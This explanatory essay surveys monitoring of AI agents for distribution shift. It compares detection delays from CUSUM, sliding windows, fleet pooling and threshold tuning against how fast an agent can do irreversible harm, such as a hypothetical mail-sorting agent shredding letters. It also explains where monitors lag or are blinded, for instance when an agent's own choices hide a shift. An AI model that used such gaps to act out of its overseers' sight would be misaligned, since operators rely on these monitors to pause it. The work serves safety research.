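If a language model answers 3,500 questions between a change and the alarm, its operators can usually still correct the bad answers. An *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, may by then have done something irreversible. Suppose the mail-sorting centre gives a language-model agent all the letters that its classifier can't read. The agent looks up addresses, redirects letters and sends those it judges undeliverable to be shredded. If the mix of letters changes and the agent starts to misjudge them, pausing it after an alarm can save only the letters that haven't yet been shredded.

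A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. After a change, a batch-level monitor needs many observations before it raises an alarm.
2. An agent can do irreversible harm in fewer actions than that.
3. So the alarm alone cannot prevent such harm.

The argument works for subtle shifts and drastic actions. It is weaker when the shift is large, when the agent makes many observations before each action, or when the harm builds up slowly.

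### Observations before the alarm, actions before the harm

The number of observations needed to detect a shift depends mostly on the shift's size. With an average run length of 10,000 observations, CUSUM takes about 217 observations to detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, and about 15 for a whole standard deviation. For a shift of five standard deviations, a test of single observations has a 90% chance of raising the alarm at the first observation after the shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated streams of tasks for language models that choose from a list of options. When every task after the change was of an unfamiliar type, two of its CUSUM monitors detected nearly all the changes, after 2 to 13 tasks on average.

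The design of the monitor can add to the delay. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) bounds the delay for a monitor that tests a sliding window of w observations every s observations. Under the paper's assumptions, the alarm almost certainly comes within w + s − 2 observations of an abrupt change, which is 218 for a window of 200 and a test every 20. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) bounds the delay for a monitor that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. This bound contains a term that grows with the square root of the normal period before the change. If an agent runs normally for 100 times as long, the term becomes at least ten times as large, although the actual delay can be shorter than the bound.

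An agent can do irreversible harm in a single action, such as running a command that deletes an archive. In the single-author preprint *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) timed a small language model in five debugging runs and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. Modgil points out that agents built on larger models are probably slower. But if a person needs five minutes to respond to an alarm, an agent acting every 1.53 seconds takes almost 200 more actions before the person responds. The alarm therefore has to pause the agent automatically. The agent may also have to wait for the monitor before it acts because, as Almansour and Tonguz note, the monitor needs time to compute its result.

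The sceptic assumes that the agent makes one observation per action. But the agent at the sorting centre might read 500 letters before it orders the first shredding. If each letter counts as an observation, a monitor has time to detect even a fairly small shift. If the agent instead shreds each letter straight after reading it, the monitor has only one observation before the first shredding.

Some harm also accumulates slowly. If the agent misdirects letters instead of shredding them, each mistake delays a letter by a few days. An alarm after 217 letters comes too late for those letters but prevents thousands more mistakes.

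### Correlated observations

Delays calculated for independent observations are too optimistic for most agents. A robot's camera shows nearly the same scene from one moment to the next, and a language-model agent may spend 50 steps on one letter. Suppose the monitored number has a correlation of ρ between neighbouring steps, ρ² between steps that are two apart, and so on. For a long stretch of n steps, the average then varies as much as the average of

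n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 0.9, the factor is 1/19, so 1,000 steps carry about as much information on the mean as 53 independent observations. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which takes about 620 independent inputs, takes almost 12,000 such steps.

A monitor that ignores the correlation also raises too many false alarms. The standard deviation of a 1,000-step average is 4.4 times what the monitor assumes, so a one-sided test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 35% of the time.

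In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by treating each robot run as one observation and keeping a single random camera image from it. They point out that several unusual images from the same run may be no stronger evidence than one. The drawback is that the monitor gets only one new observation per run.

Another option is to model the correlation. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accounts for how rewards within a run vary together, and reports much shorter detection times than standard tests. To see how this can help, suppose ρ = 0.9. A monitor can then predict each observation from the one before, with errors whose standard deviation is only 0.44 times that of the observations. If the observations suddenly jump by one standard deviation, the first prediction error is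 2.3 of its own standard deviations too high. Later errors are only 0.23 standard deviations too high, because the monitor now predicts from values that have already jumped. Modelling the correlation therefore makes an abrupt change easier to detect immediately, but doesn't offer this advantage for a gradual one.

### Data that the agent produces itself

An agent partly chooses its own observations, unlike a classifier at the sorting centre, which has no influence on which letters arrive. The agent's choices can mislead a monitor in several ways.

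If the agent starts to shred valid letters, customers complain, and the complaints end up among the agent's inputs. The monitor then detects a shift that the agent's own mistakes caused, so the alarm comes after the first harm. The agent can also hide a shift. If it marks all thick envelopes as undeliverable without opening them, a new kind of letter in thick envelopes never appears in the monitored text. And if the operators give the agent a new task, its inputs may change completely without any harm.

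Comparing actions with their results removes some of this ambiguity. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, a company preprint, propose the measure

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

where S is what the agent observes, A is its action and S′ is what it observes next. H measures the uncertainty in each of these, and I measures how much the observation and action together reveal about the result. When the warehouse robot drives onto the wet floor, its commands no longer predict its movements as well, so P falls.

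The researchers tested 21 trained agents that control a simulated running robot, under eight kinds of disturbance. Monitors of P and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, after a median of 42 windows of data. A monitor of the reward detected 44%, after a median of 184 windows. Both methods raised an alarm when a quantity moved more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. If the quantities follow a normal distribution and the windows are independent, monitoring one quantity gives a false alarm about every 370 windows, and monitoring four gives one as often as every 93. Overlapping windows and related quantities would make false alarms rarer, but part of the fourfold gain in speed may still come from having four chances to raise an alarm instead of one.

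### Steps or seconds

The time between an agent's actions varies widely, which is a problem for monitors whose score fades over time. Modgil tested a simple monitor of this kind on 20 recorded runs of a coding agent. Its score rises by 0.15 with each error, halves every 150 seconds, and triggers an alarm at 0.7. The recordings had no timestamps, so Modgil replayed them with intervals from 0 to 600 seconds between actions.

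With no time between actions, the score crossed the threshold in all 20 runs and then stayed above it almost permanently. With 60 seconds or more between actions, it never reached the threshold, because the score loses 24% of its value in 60 seconds. Even if every action fails, it levels off below the threshold at 0.15/0.24, or about 0.62. A CUSUM that counts errors per action raised the same alarms at every interval.

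Safety measures that slow an agent down may stop a monitor from raising alarms, even if it worked before. For example, if a person must approve each action, the intervals between actions may easily exceed a minute. Raising an alarm only when the score first crosses the threshold reduced the constant alarms to at most two per run, but none of the triggers Modgil tried matched the points where human annotators would have intervened.

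### Many copies of one agent

Developers often run many copies of an agent at once, and a monitor can combine their data. Suppose N copies work independently and the monitor averages one number across them at each step. The standard deviation of this average is smaller than a single copy's by a factor of √N. If all copies shift together, for instance because the supplier updated the underlying model, each step provides N times as much evidence and the detection delay is 1/N as long.

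If only one of N copies shifts, for instance because a single customer changes its files, the average across the copies moves by only 1/N of that copy's shift. Each step then gives 1/N as much evidence as monitoring that copy alone would, so detection takes about N times as long.

The table gives the delays for ten copies, assuming a shift of half a standard deviation and an average of 10,000 steps between false alarms for the whole fleet. The middle column uses Lorden's formula for very rare false alarms. The last column uses the correction for a finite average run length.

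| Monitor and shift | Steps by the simple formula | Steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, watched alone | 74 | 49 |
| Average of ten copies, all shifted | 7 | 7 |
| Average of ten copies, one shifted | 740 | 310 |
| Ten separate monitors, one copy shifted | 92 | 67 |

Monitoring the ten copies separately loses little here. Each monitor needs a stricter threshold because there are ten chances of a false alarm, but the threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of copies.

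When all ten copies shift, the fleet still takes about 70 actions in the seven steps before the alarm, so pooling does not reduce the total number of mistakes. But it stops each copy earlier in its task, which helps if an agent usually needs a few dozen steps before it can do serious damage.

Operators rarely know in advance how many copies will shift, so one compromise is to run a CUSUM for each copy and add up the totals. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), this also works well when the copies change at different times. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) compared the sum with the largest single total in a simulation of ten sensors. The sum detected the change sooner when three or more sensors had changed, and the largest total did so when only one or two had.

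*Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) proves that the sum is optimal for every possible group of changed streams in the limit of extremely rare false alarms. This limit explains the apparent conflict with that simulation, because the unchanged streams add a roughly constant amount of noise to the sum, which becomes negligible only when the threshold is very high. The noise matters at practical thresholds, so *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) recommends suppressing the unaffected streams as far as possible. Its method assumes in advance what fraction of streams will change. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) transforms each stream's score before summing, and proves that a suitable transformation gives the shortest delay for shifts in a normal mean.

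Sometimes operators want to pause the whole fleet only if at least η copies have changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes a method that adds up only the N − η + 1 smallest of the N copies' totals. With ten copies and η = 3, these are the eight smallest. If only two copies have changed, their high totals are left out of the sum, but if three have changed, at least one of their totals is included.

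### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold shortens the delay but pauses the agent more often for no reason. A simple model shows how much operators can gain this way. Let b be the threshold in nats of evidence, and suppose the monitor raises a false alarm with a probability of e^(−b) per step. After a shift, evidence arrives at K nats per step, so the delay is b/K. A needless pause costs c, shifts begin with a probability of r per step, and the agent does harm h at every step between the shift and the alarm. The average cost per step is then

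c · e^(−b) + r · h · b/K

The first term falls as b rises and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best threshold:

b = ln(cK/(rh))

Suppose a pause does 10 units of harm and each step between a shift and the alarm does 1 unit. Shifts occur once per 100,000 steps, and each is half a standard deviation, which gives 0.125 nats of evidence per step. The best threshold is then ln(125,000), or 11.7 nats, and the delay is about 94 steps. If each harmful step is 100 times as bad, the best threshold falls to 7.1 nats and the delay to 57 steps. The delay shrinks by only 39%, while false alarms become 100 times as frequent, at one every 1,250 steps. The harm done between a shift and the alarm rises from 94 units to about 5,700.

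Doubling the monitor's evidence from 0.125 to 0.25 nats per step, with the original harm of 1, cuts the delay to about 50 steps. This shortens the delay more than the optimal response to a hundredfold increase in harm does, and it also makes false alarms rarer. Operators could get more evidence from a better representation or from data on the results of the agent's actions.

The model assumes that harm grows steadily with each step, but an agent could also do serious harm in a single step. If it destroys an archive ten steps after the shift, the alarm has to come within ten steps, which requires a threshold of 1.25 nats. By the same formula, the agent would then pause needlessly every three or four steps. The formula is crude at such low thresholds, but an agent that stops so often is in effect under constant supervision. Similarly, when rh exceeds cK, the best threshold in the model is below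 zero, so the agent should not act without supervision at all.

### Measured delays

Luo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. Their monitor trains a neural network to identify the more recent of two images. If nothing has shifted, the network does no better than chance. The monitor bets on each answer, multiplying its wealth by 1.46 if the network is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100, a threshold that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%.

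The reference data came from the morning and afternoon, and the new runs from the evening, as the light faded. The new method raised an alarm after 14.45 runs on average over 100 trials. That is close to the fastest possible, because even a network that is always right needs 13 runs to reach a wealth of 100. A conformal test martingale took 161 runs and missed the shift in 34 trials. A version that used features from a pretrained network took 37 runs and missed the shift in one trial. The new method raised two false alarms in 300 trials without a shift.

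The researchers also tested a robot that floats over a smooth table and docks at a visual target. After each run they stuck another white strip over the target. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30, so the operators would have had nine runs to respond. The test was a single sequence of runs, and the researchers deliberately made the damage gradual.

An alarm is more likely to come too late when the change is abrupt. When Luo and colleagues tilted the aircraft's camera, the alarm took 21.8 runs on average. They verified that such a tilt can make the aircraft leave the runway. If that happened on the first run, the alarm would come about 20 runs too late. They say their method is not meant to trigger safety interventions within a run and is useful mainly for gradual changes. A large fleet could detect a rapid change sooner, because each robot supplies its own runs,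 but only if the change doesn't cause immediate failure.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitored two agents that were still learning a game. One agent sees the colour of the goal and sends messages, and the other moves towards a landmark. Halfway through training, after 20,000 episodes of 25 steps, the researchers changed either the rewarded target or the colours of the landmarks. Their detector smooths the total reward per episode, measures how strongly the smoothed value fluctuates, and compares recent fluctuations with earlier ones in a KS test. They also tried it without the fluctuation step, and with the KS test alone. The averages over three runs per scenario were:

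| Detector | Target changed: delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Colours changed: delay in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 251 | 11 | 262 | 8 |
| Without the fluctuation step | 104 | 298 | 52 | 300 |
| KS test alone | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 |

The version without the fluctuation step had the shortest delays, but it raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed and about as often afterwards. Random alarms at that rate would produce similar delays. The full detector raised an alarm only about every 2,000 episodes before the change, so its delays of around 250 episodes, or more than 6,000 steps, are evidence that it detected the change. The delays are also sensitive to the settings. Smoothing over ten episodes instead of eight increased the delay for the colour change from 262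 to 1,100 episodes. The agents were still learning, so their rewards would have drifted anyway, and an agent that had finished learning might be easier to monitor.

Saeed and colleagues measured much shorter delays. Each of their streams contained 200 ordinary tasks followed by 200 that came partly or wholly from a changed source. To change the class frequencies, they used news articles in which the most common topic was 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest. A chi-squared test compared the frequencies of the model's predicted labels in a window of 50 tasks with their usual frequencies. When the change affected all new tasks, the test detected it in 95% of streams for a small model and 99% for a larger one, after about 36 new tasks, when they filled nearly three quarters of the window. When the change affected half of the new tasks, the detection rates were 80% and 86%. Monitors of the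 model's confidence or embeddings detected at most 1% of these changes, because each article looked ordinary.

The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of unchanged streams. When they checked it on 50 new streams per model, it raised false alarms in 6% of streams for one model and 10% for the other. They consider their calibration somewhat optimistic, although five or more false alarms in 50 streams would occur about one time in ten at a true rate of 5%. The changes in class frequency did not always reduce accuracy. The small model was more accurate on the articles with changed class frequencies than on its usual mix of tasks, but the larger model's accuracy fell from 91% on its usual tasks to 87% on the most uneven set of articles.

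### Testing within a single run

A sequential test can also monitor one run of one agent. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from a *verifier*, a second model that scores the agent's work after each step. They collect runs with known outcomes and train a classifier for each step to estimate the probability g that a run with these scores will succeed. The test statistic is

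M = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π)

where π is the usual share of successful runs. It estimates how much more likely the scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. If half of all runs succeed and g has fallen to 20%, M is 4.

If M were exact, a threshold of 1/α (20 for a level of 5%) would keep the monitor from stopping more than a fraction α of successful runs. But M is only an estimate, so Sadhuka and colleagues take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest value of M in each, and place the threshold above nearly all of these values. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes this threshold as less conservative and more powerful in practice, but with a weaker guarantee, since an unlucky set of runs can make it too low. With the researchers' settings, a level of 5% requires at least 116 successful runs just to set the threshold.

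On a set of mathematics problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, the method stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. On a set of questions that require several pieces of information, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs but also stopped 31% of successful ones. Operators who only want to save computing time may accept such rates, but stopping three in ten successful runs would be a serious loss if the agent does useful work.

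These delays are much shorter than those of most batch monitors, partly because the method solves an easier problem. It relies on examples of failing runs, whereas a batch test needs only a reference sample from normal operation. A new kind of failure may produce scores that resemble those of successful runs. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so operators could use a batch test to detect when the labelled runs have become outdated. The failures Sadhuka and colleagues study are wrong answers, not harmful actions, and they mention the early detection of harmful runs only as a future application. *Learn then Bet* (2026) extends the approach by building the requirements for false alarms and detection into the monitor's training.

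### Responses other than a full stop

None of these experiments used a batch test to pause an agent in real deployment. Hafez and colleagues describe a component that would adjust an agent's observations and actions after an alarm, but they have not tested it. Saeed and colleagues tested a response in simulated streams. Their models decline to answer when the estimated risk of error exceeds a limit, and they lower that limit after an alarm.

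The effect varied between tasks. On exam-style questions from many subjects, the share of streams in which more than 10% of the answers were wrong fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the news articles with the most uneven topics, the share fell from 20% to zero for the larger model, which then answered 86% of the articles instead of 94%. On customer requests that often matched none of the listed options, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the small model, possibly in part because it answered only about nine of 200 requests after the switch, so a single mistake was enough to exceed 10%.

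A milder response can come earlier. If the alarm in the threshold model only requires approval for a while, with a loss of 1 instead of 10, the best threshold falls from 11.7 to 9.4 nats and the delay falls from 94 steps to about 75. Operators could combine the two responses, with a low threshold for extra checks and a higher one for a full stop. A full stop can itself do damage, for example by leaving an agent's file transfer half finished.

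Requiring approval for every irreversible action, whether or not an alarm has gone off, avoids having to detect a shift before it does harm. At the sorting centre, the agent could redirect letters freely but would need a clerk's consent to shred one. This works only if the clerk can recognise a mistake. If the agent suddenly starts asking to shred half of the letters from one district, each request may look reasonable on its own, and a clerk who sees them one at a time may approve them all. The clerk also needs to see how the requests as a whole have changed, which a batch test can show.

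If each action yields one observation, slowing the agent down spreads its mistakes over a longer period but does not reduce the number it makes before the alarm. A slower pace does help if evidence arrives independently of the agent's actions, as customer complaints do, or if a person has to respond to the alarm.

Postponing only the irreversible actions is more effective. The sorting centre could keep the letters that the agent marks for shredding in a box until the agent has read another 500. A monitor that takes 217 observations on average to detect a small shift would then usually raise the alarm while the first wrongly marked letters were still in the box. The delay requires storage space, but it also gives the batch test the time it needs. This method fails for actions that cannot wait, such as braking a car.

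An agent can also ask for help whenever it is unsure, which needs no batch. But a shift can produce confident mistakes. On requests to a bank and financial news, Saeed and colleagues' small model got 30% to 60% of its most confident answers wrong, even among the top 5%.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests for evidence of safety rather than evidence of harm. A language model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. For each of 15 possible confidence limits, a betting test assumes that acting above the limit is unsafe and accumulates evidence against that assumption. If operators let the model act only where this evidence is strong, a slow test delays useful work rather than allowing harm. This protects a new system better than an established one, because evidence of safety from before a shift may no longer apply after it.
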